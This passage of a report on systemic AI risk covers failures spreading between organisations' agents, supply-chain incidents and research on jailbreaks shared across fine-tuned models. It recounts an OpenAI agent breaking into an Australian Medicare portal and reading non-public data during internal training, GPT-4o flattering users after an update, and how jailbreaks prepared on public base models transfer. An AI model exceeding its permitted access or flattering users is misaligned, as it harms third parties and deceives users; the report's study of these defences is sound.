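The bank's agent and the hospital's agent might also talk to each other directly, for instance to agree on a payment plan for a patient. Software companies have published standards for this, such as the Agent2Agent protocol. A free-text message can contain a fact, a request or an attempt at manipulation, and the agent that receives it has to work out which.

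A failure can spread this way without an attacker. If the hospital's agent misreads $1,900 as $19,000, the bank's agent may treat the figure as confirmed because it came from a trusted partner, and the tax office's agent may flag the patient's return for audit because the medical deduction looks implausible. Jenkins and colleagues want developers to analyse such cascades before deploying agents. They also point out that agents can behave differently in a chain than alone. The hospital and the bank could each test their own agent thoroughly and still know little about how the two will behave together.

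Stopping a failure is harder when several organisations are involved. If the patient withdraws permission to share their details, the bank's agent may keep acting as if it still had permission, and other recipients may already have stored the data. An investigator at the hospital may find that the logs they need belong to the bank. These points are the judgement of experts at a workshop, and nobody seems to have measured how often failures spread between different firms' agents.

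A single agent's permissions are therefore a poor guide to what it can help bring about. Suppose the hospital's agent can open patient records but its only outside contact is the bank's agent, which holds no patient records but can email anyone. Each agent might pass its own organisation's security review, but together they create a path from the patient records to any email address. Ruan argues more generally that safety depends on the whole system of agents as well as on each model, and this argument doesn't depend on Ruan's blockchain. A reviewer assessing the blast radius of the hospital's agent has to follow its connections through the bank's agent and beyond, much as an engineer counts the machines an intruder can reach.

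### The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health system that it could reach only over the public internet. OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

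The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, ran the portal. The agent found a vulnerability and got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time (18 June UTC).

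The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way to regain access. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that in late September, with investigations still under way, the government had no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). By then the government had closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

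Nobody in the Australian government knew about the incident for almost twelve weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the direct implications as minor, but called the incident "completely unacceptable" and warned that a similar one elsewhere might be more serious.

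OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the unauthorised access happened "during internal training and evaluation", so the agent was not part of any hospital's, insurer's or health agency's deployment. Even if Australia had isolated every AI system in its health sector from every other sector, the agent would still have found the same vulnerable portal, because sector segmentation doesn't restrict an outside agent that attacks an ordinary public website.

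The agent moved on to Services Australia presumably because it and the first agency both publish figures on health spending, a link that a diagram of the networks would not have shown. The agent also didn't need a connection between the two agencies. This was not lateral movement, because it didn't use the first agency to get into the second.

Other barriers could have stopped or limited the breach. OpenAI could have restricted the agent to a list of approved sites, or to reading public pages. Separating the portal from the rest of Services Australia would limit what an intruder could reach from it. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, advises government and large companies to separate internet-facing services from one another and from the internal network, and to give the accounts behind those services as few privileges as possible.

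Such a barrier may have protected the patient records in June, but the evidence fits another explanation equally well. The agent's task was to find spending figures, so it may have had no reason to look for patient records.

### Permeability

One way to contain agents would be to let them deal only with each other in a closed market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, examines how far that could go. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. A sandbox economy's permeability is the extent to which events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa.

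A less permeable agent economy is safer. The researchers cite as a warning the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading programs caused share prices to collapse suddenly. A similar crash in a closed agent economy would hurt only the agents' accounts, but in a permeable one it could spread to people's savings and wages before anyone had time to react.

But the researchers conclude that a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless", because an agent in it could not book a real hotel room or pay a real supplier. Any useful sandbox therefore has some interface with the human economy, and the practical question is how much can pass through it. Among other things, the researchers propose a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money, which would still connect the two economies. They also suggest that semi-isolated markets may help limit contagion,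 though the paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate by how much.

Tomašev and colleagues expect decisions about permeability to differ by sector. High-risk sectors might require developers to test agents in a sealed environment first, while low-risk sectors might not. This would be a form of sector segmentation at the testing stage. A hospital agent that passed would still have to connect to real systems, where its behaviour might change once it deals with agents that were not in the test.

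Permeability also depends on many actors' choices, so no single actor controls it. If the bank connects its agent to a new payment service, the hospital becomes more exposed without having changed anything. The hospital could demand that its partners ask before adding connections, but the bank has thousands of other customers and may decline. The researchers expect a large and permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless someone coordinates these choices.

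### Narrow permissions and checked conduits

Most tasks need only a few permissions, so an organisation can withhold the rest from an agent without making it much less useful. ASD (2026) gave similar advice to individuals on 11 August, a month before OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal. It advised them to use agents only for low-risk tasks with no sensitive data, to avoid giving agents broad access or authority, and to have a person review and approve what agents do.

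Jenkins and colleagues discuss a hybrid design that suits organisations better. Developers write fixed checks around certain actions in ordinary code and leave the rest of the agent's reasoning flexible. The hospital's agent could then plan a payment in any way, but a simple program would block any payment to an account that staff had not approved. An instruction injected through the letter might fool the agent, but it can't affect the check because the program doesn't read the letter.

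The table applies this approach to the four routes.

| Route | Narrower arrangement | What the organisations give up | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors and tokens | Short-lived tokens that open few records and work only from known addresses | Time for setup and repairs | Misuse from the vendor's own servers |
| Documents and email | The agent that reads outside text cannot send messages or pay | Speed, since each action needs a second step | False facts that the second step accepts |
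| Shared memory | A separate store for each organisation, with expiry dates | Lessons from other customers' work | Text that an attacker plants in the organisation's own store |
| Messages between agents | Fixed fields with limits on the values | Negotiation in free text | Wrong values within the limits |

How much the organisations give up depends on what they exchange. Hospitals and banks exchanged payments in fixed formats long before they had agents, so a conduit that accepts only amounts and account numbers restricts them very little. The misread bill of $19,000 would also fail a check against the hospital's price list. Referral letters and disputed charges are harder to handle because much of the important information is in free text. The hospital can still let an agent read them if that agent cannot act, but then somebody has to review its suggestions.

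People can make only a limited number of such checks. Jenkins and colleagues warn that if an agent asked for consent at every step, its users would learn to click "yes" out of habit, as they have with cookie banners. An organisation would do better to require human approval only for a few actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as a payment above a certain sum or a change to a patient's medication.

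Narrow permissions probably preserve most of an agent's benefit for routine work. Okta's experience is some evidence that they also stop real thefts, but it involved a stolen token, not a deceived agent. A better test would give the same agents the same office tasks under broad and narrow permissions, then count the tasks they finish and the attacks that succeed. The results would apply only to agents whose owners accept the limits, and Services Australia had no control over the permissions of the agent that broke into its portal.

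## Supplier failures that reached many sectors at once

A hospital that limits its agent's permissions and checks every conduit still has to accept software changes from the outside companies that supply its database, antivirus program and AI model gateway. Banks, grid operators and tax offices also depend on outside suppliers, often the same ones. A bad update from a shared supplier would be a common-cause failure.

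Shared suppliers have already failed on a large scale in ordinary software, and recently in AI software too. These failures show how much segmentation helps after a supplier fails.

### How a bad update gets past the boundary

An update usually enters a segment like this:

1. The supplier builds the update and signs it with a cryptographic key, so that customers can check who made it.
2. The hospital's firewall lets the update through, because someone approved that connection when the hospital bought the product.
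3. The hospital's computer checks the signature, finds it valid and installs the update, often automatically and with an administrator's rights.
4. The new code runs inside the segment with all the access the old code had.

The same thing happens at the bank, and every control at both places has worked as designed. A signature only proves where an update came from, so a harmful update will still have a valid one if an attacker tampers with the software before the supplier signs it, or if the supplier makes a mistake. NotPetya also got into Maersk through a supplier's update. Refusing all updates would be worse, since updates also repair flaws like the one the worm used at Davis-Besse.

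In the earlier counting example, ten closed segments of 100 machines limited an intruder to 99 others. Now suppose one machine in each segment runs the same monitoring program, and the intruder hides in an update to it. The intruder starts with a machine in every segment and, on the same pessimistic assumption, can reach all 1,000 despite the walls between segments. If each owner had put the monitoring machine in a small inner segment with four others, these walls inside each sector would have limited the intruder to 50 machines.

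In the cases below, an organisation counts as exposed if the bad update or outage reached it, and as harmed if it then lost data, service or money.

### SolarWinds in 2020

The US company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that network staff use to monitor their machines. Orion connects to much of the network and often holds passwords for it, which makes it an excellent starting point for an intruder. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and hid a program in the software. SolarWinds signed the altered software and sent it to customers from March 2020.

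The hidden program waited for up to two weeks, then contacted a server outside the victim's network and sent details that identified the organisation. The hackers could then choose which organisations to pursue.

According to GAO, Congress's audit office, SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the bad update, and the hackers went after a smaller set of valuable ones, mainly to spy on them. In February 2021, White House cybersecurity official Anne Neuberger put the known victims at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reported that the hackers had complete access to files and email there. Neuberger said potential access "far exceeded the number of known compromises" (HSToday, *Neuberger*). Many of the companies were technology firms, whose products could have given the hackers access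 to other customers.

About 109 of the 18,000 customers, or 0.6%, were victims. Most of the others probably escaped because the hackers weren't interested in them, not because of segmentation. Spies who want to stay hidden have good reason not to use most of their access. A criminal gang or a destructive state attacker with the same access might have used all of it.

There is some direct evidence that a local barrier worked. In June 2021 Brandon Wales, then acting head of CISA, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the hidden program. CISA had seen the hackers get no further in networks set up this way. Wales added that some agencies could not work under such a rule. Organisations did not need to know about the attack for the firewall to work, because it kept their monitoring servers from contacting unknown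 internet addresses, which such servers rarely need to do.

Recovery was slow because nobody noticed the intrusion for months. The security company FireEye detected hackers in its own systems in November 2020 and later traced them to Orion. The government dissolved its emergency coordination group in April 2021, but GAO found that CISA and some of the affected agencies kept working on the incident afterwards. More than a year after the discovery, Representative Carolyn Maloney was still complaining about the pace of the removal work (House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response*, 2022).

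### CrowdStrike in July 2024

The CrowdStrike failure was accidental. The company's security program, Falcon, runs in the Windows kernel so that it can monitor the rest of the machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file describing a new kind of attack to look for. The file used 21 input fields, but the part of Falcon that read it supplied only 20 values. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it was not allowed to access, which crashed Windows. When the machine restarted, Falcon loaded the same file and usually crashed Windows again.

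CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but many of those stuck restarting could not stay running long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to go to them one by one, start them in a repair mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key, which some companies had stored on servers that had crashed too.

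Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike failure took down 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of those in use. CrowdStrike had more than 29,000 customers at the time, but nobody seems to have counted how many lost service. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the failure disrupted about a quarter of the 500 largest US companies and cost them $5.4 billion, with the largest losses in health care and banking. Airlines, broadcasters and emergency call centres also lost systems. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of the affected Windows machines were back by 25 July, six days after the failure, and about 99% by 29 July.

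Separating the hospital's network from the bank's would have made no difference, because each machine downloaded the file itself. CrowdStrike let customers hold back new versions of the Falcon program until they had tested them, but that setting did not cover files like this one, so even some customers who used it were hit. Most of the unaffected machines were switched off, ran macOS or Linux, or belonged to organisations that used another security product.

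Organizations' own systems had more effect on how long the disruption lasted. The outside supplier's mistake disrupted the large US airlines to roughly the same degree at first, and most were flying close to normally again within a day or two. Delta, however, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up.

The effect on hospitals is less clear. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who monitored hospital networks from outside, reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that 759 of 2,232 US hospitals had disruptions during the outage. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether those networks ran its software. One of Microsoft's cloud regions also failed that night for an unrelated reason, and may have caused some of the disruptions.

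### LiteLLM in March and October 2026

LiteLLM, a gateway to more than 100 models, is an example from the AI stack. It holds the customer's keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers. According to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), an intruder who takes over one LiteLLM server gets the keys to every model account behind it. A hospital and a bank may each run their own copy, but both depend on LiteLLM's publisher.

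Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. The March attack began with one of LiteLLM's own suppliers, Aqua Security. LiteLLM's build system used the company's Trivy program, which scans code for security flaws. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), a hacking group called TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, and the build system installed the compromised version automatically. This exposed a token that let the group upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library where programmers download Python software. These versions searched the computers that installed them for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent what they found to the attackers.

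Sources disagree on how long the two versions were available on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, which news reports repeated in August. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The longer period fits the download count better. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads come to about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate, which is plausible if the other users had pinned different versions. Over 40 minutes, they would come to almost 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate.

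The number of organisations is harder to establish, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day. In August the security company CloudSEK (2026) announced that it had identified more than 2,500 organisations that the incident might have affected, in sectors including technology, finance, telecoms, manufacturing and logistics. It also reported a figure of 434,000 software pipelines, which appeared in headlines. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) describes the 434,000 as files that the attackers captured, and warns that the totals "are not a victim count". One organisation could account for thousands of files.

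Even the 2,500 may include organisations that never installed the compromised LiteLLM versions. Corgea (2026), a security vendor, notes that the exposure data come from TeamPCP's wider campaign. It cites another company's analysis, which found 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations for 19 to 24 March, a period that began five days before the LiteLLM versions appeared.

Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI companies, is the clearest confirmed victim. It described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the breach may have exposed information about several competing AI developers through one contractor. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes, including source code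 and database records. *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* (Smalley) puts the gang's claim at hundreds of gigabytes, and Mercor did not answer questions about the claim. When SANS Internet Storm Center reviewed claims that the hackers had also hit AstraZeneca and Databricks, neither company had confirmed them.

LiteLLM published a clean version on 30 March, six days after the attack. Recovery should have taken customers longer, because removing the bad package did not secure credentials that had already been stolen. Each customer had to identify every password and key the infected computer could access and replace them all.

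The October attack came through LiteLLM's own release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file, but did not cancel the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's code repositories. The tool needed a token so that agents could propose code changes. That token could have come from a separate account with narrow permissions, which would probably have made the attack much less serious.

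The attacker used the owner's token to steal tokens from two engineers. LiteLLM normally required approval for a release from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. The attacker used one stolen identity to start a release and another to approve it. The official system then built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October.

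LiteLLM learned of the bad release shortly before 13:00. PyPI downloads stopped at 13:23, but the Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the gateway, stayed up until 14:20 because the staff with access to them were asleep. By then users had downloaded the bad package about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they opened. A customer who heard about the attack only when the last images came down had less than two hours to replace its keys before those attempts began. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, but that is too early to conclude that none occurred.

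A precaution that protected customers in the first attack could fail in the second. In March, customers who ran the official Docker image were safe because LiteLLM built it from fixed versions of its components. A hospital that then switched to the Docker image could have been affected in October if its settings fetched the newest image. Customers who requested an exact older version were safe both times. According to the Korean summary, users of LiteLLM's separate enterprise registry were also safe in October.

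### Overlapping outages in September and November 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had service problems at the same time. A hospital that had arranged to fall back on ChatGPT if Claude failed would have had problems with both. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* collect the providers' differing accounts.

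| Service | Start of trouble (UTC) | Length | What the provider said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | Nearly three hours | An "infrastructure issue" affected the website, the API and its coding and office tools |
| Grok | 13:30 | About three and a half hours for some services | An outage hit the company's computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT | About 14:43 | 34 minutes, then a second period of errors | A routing error stopped some users from reaching ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex |

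SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", other companies that use its machines, but neither report names them. Claude's trouble began within minutes of Grok's and lasted about as long, as one would expect if Anthropic had been running some of its models in Memphis. But Anthropic did not name an outside supplier, and the timing alone doesn't prove that it was using Memphis. OpenAI's failure looks less connected, since it began more than an hour later and OpenAI gave a specific cause.

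CircleID also checked for a failure at the infrastructure suppliers. Microsoft and Amazon had reported no major incidents in their clouds at the time, and neither had the internet company Cloudflare. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no outage. Xinhua reports that no public information confirmed a common cause for all three outages.

How suspicious the overlap is depends on how often each service fails on its own. If each has a noticeable outage on one day in twenty, independently of the others, all three will fail on the same day about once in 22 years. If the rate is one day in five, that will happen about three times a year. Status pages list many small incidents, so counting those will turn up many coincidences.

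A cluster of outages in November caused much more alarm. Within about a week, Microsoft's email service failed, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide, United Airlines delayed departures, and some JPMorgan Chase customers could not use their accounts. People online suspected rogue AI agents, but the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

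The organisations' own explanations have little in common. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Chase blamed an internal software bug, the FAA a flood of traffic that disrupted old equipment, and Microsoft a months-old bug that coincided with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received nearly six million US complaints in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but it had counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five.

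If major outages happen independently at a rate of five every 30 days, the average week has 1.17 of them. The Poisson distribution then gives roughly an 11% chance of three or more in a given week, or about six such weeks a year. The November week was unusual in how many people it affected, but three outages can fall in the same week without a common cause.

There may have been an indirect link. Experts told Walker that institutions were hurrying to update old software because AI models had become so good at finding its flaws, and hurried updates cause outages. If so, AI raised the risk for many organisations at once, although each one failed in its own way. This is different from the failure of a shared component. To show a common cause, an investigator needs to find the component and show that organisations that didn't depend on it kept working.

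### A change in the model itself

Unlike the failures above, one in April 2025 came from a change to the AI model itself, and it affected hundreds of millions of people. On 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad plans and apparent delusions. OpenAI began restoring the older version on 28 April, which took about a day.

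OpenAI's explanation shows how a bad model update can pass inspection. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It later called the release the wrong decision.

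ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and nobody has counted how many of them came to harm. Customers would have found the update harder to detect than a crashed computer, which is obvious, or a stolen key, which may leave a trace in a log. An overly agreeable model still answers promptly and in the usual format. If the hospital's assistant had started to endorse doctors' mistaken first guesses and the bank's had started to approve of weak loan applications, each organisation would have had to notice that its assistant's judgement had changed, and neither would have had much reason to contact the other.

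The failure did not reach software developers who had built on the dated versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI also sold. Those versions did not change, so the developers kept the behaviour they had tested, but they also missed improvements until they moved to a newer version.

### Losing a provider by government order

Customers can also lose a shared provider for legal reasons, even when its software still works. In late February 2026, President Trump told all US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon and some other agencies had up to six months to phase the products out. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order about a month later.

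The order went to agencies with unrelated work and separate networks, but that separation didn't protect them because they all used the same supplier. Agencies with another provider ready had an easier time. Reuters reported within days that the State Department was moving its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model. Swapping the model behind a chatbot is fairly simple. An agency that had spent a year tuning its instructions, tools and tests to one model would probably need much longer, which may be one reason for the six months.

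Switching between editions from the same provider would not have helped. It also would not have helped when customers lost both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the separate June order.

### Exposed and harmed organisations

| Case | Exposed | Known harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Nearly 18,000 customers | Nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | Months, and over a year for some agencies |
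| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Many of its 29,000 customers | 8.5 million machines | Six days for 97% of machines |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Perhaps 2,500 organisations, some through other software | Mercor confirmed, others unconfirmed | Six days to a clean version, unknown for stolen keys |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 downloads | No confirmed breach by 26 October | Under three hours to remove the release, unknown for stolen keys |
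| AI outages, September 2026 | Customers of three providers, no count | Lost service, no count | From 34 minutes to about three and a half hours |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 500 million weekly users | No count | About four days |

The rows measure different things, so dividing the third column by the second does not give the protective effect of segmentation. An attacker who steals credentials has to do more work for each victim, so the harm comes later and to fewer organisations. Some of those organisations never find out or never tell anyone, so the single confirmed victim of the March LiteLLM attack is a minimum. A faulty update causes harm without further work from anybody, and nearly every running Windows machine that loaded CrowdStrike's file crashed.

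That difference determines where a local barrier can still help. After a malicious update, the attacker has to send instructions in or data out, and then move on to something valuable. Networks that blocked their Orion servers from contacting the internet stopped the attack at that point. The equivalent for LiteLLM is to run the gateway on a machine that holds only the model keys it needs and can contact only a short list of addresses, and to set a spending limit on each key. Attackers who found a way to send data out would still get those keys, but not the patient records or the administrator's password.

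A faulty update or an outage has no such second step to block. Customers limited the damage by holding back the change, as those on dated versions of GPT-4o did, or by having something different to fall back on. Neither measure depends on a customer's sector or on whether its network is separate from other customers' networks. A hospital could keep its network entirely separate from a bank's and still have neither measure in place.

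## Weaknesses that deployments inherit from a shared base model

Customers can sometimes hold back a supplier's bad update, but not a weakness that was already in the base model they built on. Suppose the hospital and the bank each fine-tune the same base model on their own records, on their own machines, and never exchange a file. Fine-tuning usually changes a model rather little, so their models can still share weaknesses from the base model.

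### What fine-tuning leaves in place

A base model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, a long stage in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Fine-tuning is tiny by comparison. In *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025), each fine-tuning run on an open model with about 7 billion weights made one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples and took about 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. Developers also keep each adjustment of the weights small, since large ones can damage the model's general abilities.

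Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small add-on. Where the base model has a grid of weights W₀, the fine-tuned model uses W₀ + (α/r)BA. A and B are two thin grids of new weights, r (the rank) sets how thin they are, and α sets how strongly they count. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. W₀ still contains everything the base model learned, including any weaknesses, and the add-on can only compensate for them.

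Measurements inside models partly support this picture. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, stayed above 0.96. But the similarity fell as low as 0.557 when measured on much finer features extracted from the activations. Fine-tuning preserves the broad structure of the activations but changes many details, and it isn't obvious in advance whether a given weakness depends on the structure or the details.

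Other researchers have traced circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that do a particular job together. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several such studies. In one, fine-tuning strengthened a circuit that the model already used to keep track of the people and things in a text. In another, it added a thin wrapper around existing abilities. In a third, a common method of training models on people's preferences bypassed an ability from pretraining without removing it. This last result is the most worrying for safety, because a model that has learned to refuse a request may still be able to fulfil it, and an unusual input might make it do so.

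### Jailbreaks prepared on a public base model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Tan and colleagues tested whether an attacker who has only the public base model can prepare jailbreaks that work on other people's private versions of it.

In one study, researchers took eight open chat models from five developers and made five fine-tuned versions of each, for a total of 40 targets: two versions for general instructions, two for programming and one for mathematics. The simulated attacker had a complete copy of the base model and knew which base each target came from, but could not query the target and knew nothing about its training data. The attacker practised on other fine-tuned versions of the same base. The researchers then tried 100 harmful requests on each target and counted how often a jailbreak worked on both the base and the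 target.

The average success rate ranged from 62.6% for versions of Llama 2 13B to 89.0% for versions of a DeepSeek model. Without a jailbreak, the models complied with almost none of the requests. Attacks that made no use of the target's base stayed below 26%, while one that the researchers had prepared partly on that base reached 40.2%.

Those weaker attacks also used cruder methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base. Tan and colleagues also ran a fairer test, using the same method throughout and changing only the model on which they prepared the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually worked best on descendants of the model they were prepared on, but many also worked on more than 60% of requests to descendants of a different base. Those prepared on Llama 2 13B did worst on other bases' descendants, working on about 37% of requests on average. In one case, jailbreaks prepared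 on a Qwen model worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. If the bank switched to a different base model from the hospital's, it would probably gain some protection, but less than it might hope.

Extra safety training on human preferences helped a little. The rate for one DeepSeek version fell from 83% to 70%, but across all eight bases it was still between 54% and 76%. Six existing defences left the rate at 47% or more on the four bases where they were tested.

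The researchers' own defence did better. Before fine-tuning, the customer secretly reorders and rescales the base model's internal parts without changing its answers. Jailbreaks prepared on the public version then worked only 18% to 31% of the time. This is somewhat puzzling, because a model that gives the same answers has the same weaknesses until fine-tuning starts, and reordering alone shouldn't alter how fine-tuning proceeds. Perhaps the rescaling pushes fine-tuning in a different direction. If other teams can reproduce the result, each sector could give its copy its own secret arrangement, which would cost far less than training separate base models.

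One batch of jailbreaks might therefore work against all four organisations' assistants in the running example, but the attacker would still have to deliver it to each. A separate network can keep an outsider from typing into the grid operator's internal assistant, but it can't stop an attacker from putting a line of text in a referral letter. Similarly, US agencies run air-gapped copies of Nemotron. Anyone can download the same weights and practise on them indefinitely, but they would still need a way to get the text into the agencies' systems.

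The experiment differs from a hospital's situation in several ways. Its models have 7 to 13 billion weights, and most commercial assistants are probably far larger. The researchers counted harmful answers, while a hospital would worry more about an agent that misuses its tools. Customers of a closed model also have some protection, because attackers don't have its weights to practise on. A leak of the weights would remove that protection, and attackers can already practise on many closed models by buying access.

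### How many attacks it takes to break every model

To judge how exposed a whole economy is, a regulator needs to know both how often attacks succeed against single models and whether an attacker needs a new attack for each model or can reuse a few. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose measuring this reuse with systemic adversarial robustness, which is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. A low value means the models share weaknesses.

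Take four models, A to D, and suppose that the attacks in each row of the table are the only ones that exist.

| Pool | What each attack breaks | Attacks needed for all four | Systemic robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping weaknesses | Attack 1: A, B and C. Attack 2: C and D | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Separate weaknesses | Attacks 1 to 4: one model each | 4 | 4/4 = 1 |

An attacker can break every model in either pool, but needs only half as many attacks for the overlapping pool. Testing each model separately would make the pools look equally weak. The gap in the number of attacks widens if breaking three of the four models is enough, which takes one attack in the overlapping pool (0.25) and three in the other (0.75).

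Real models have too many possible inputs to check them all, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the smallest number of inputs that together break every model in the pool. Their program searches for one input that breaks as many models as possible, sets the broken models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. The resulting count can be too high but never too low. For a pool of eight models, it could be up to about three times the true minimum (1 + ln 8 ≈ 3.1), even if every search found the best possible input.

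They applied this to a pool of eight models from five developers and to a less varied pool of five Qwen models and one Llama. They then fine-tuned all the models on the outputs of a single teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and after that on those of a second, Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks per harmful request, over 100 requests.

| Pool and goal | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 as well |
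|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, break all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, break all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The eight original models were already less independent than one would expect of eight models, since two attacks were typically enough to break half of them. Shared teachers reduced independence further in both pools, though at different stages. DeepSeek-R1 caused most of this loss in the pool of eight, and Opus 4.6 caused most of it in the pool of six, where a single attack almost always broke half the models by the end. The researchers don't have a clear explanation for the difference.

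Part of the decline may come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's refusals whichever model is the teacher. If each model becomes easier to break, any one attack will break more of them. A control pool in which every model learned from a different teacher would help to separate this effect from the effect of sharing a teacher. There is some evidence that sharing a teacher matters too. In a pool of ten small language models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced systemic robustness by 15.0% and the robustness of individual models by only 5.3%, though the two measures aren't in the same units. The pattern was clearer in 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. After they learned from a common teacher, it took far fewer attacks to break them as a group, but they were hardly any easier to break individually.

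The result matters for segmentation because developers often train their models on the outputs of a few stronger ones. The hospital and the bank could buy from different companies and still have models trained on the outputs of the same model. These counts cover only deliberate attacks. Different companies' models may also make the same ordinary mistakes, but that has to be measured separately.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

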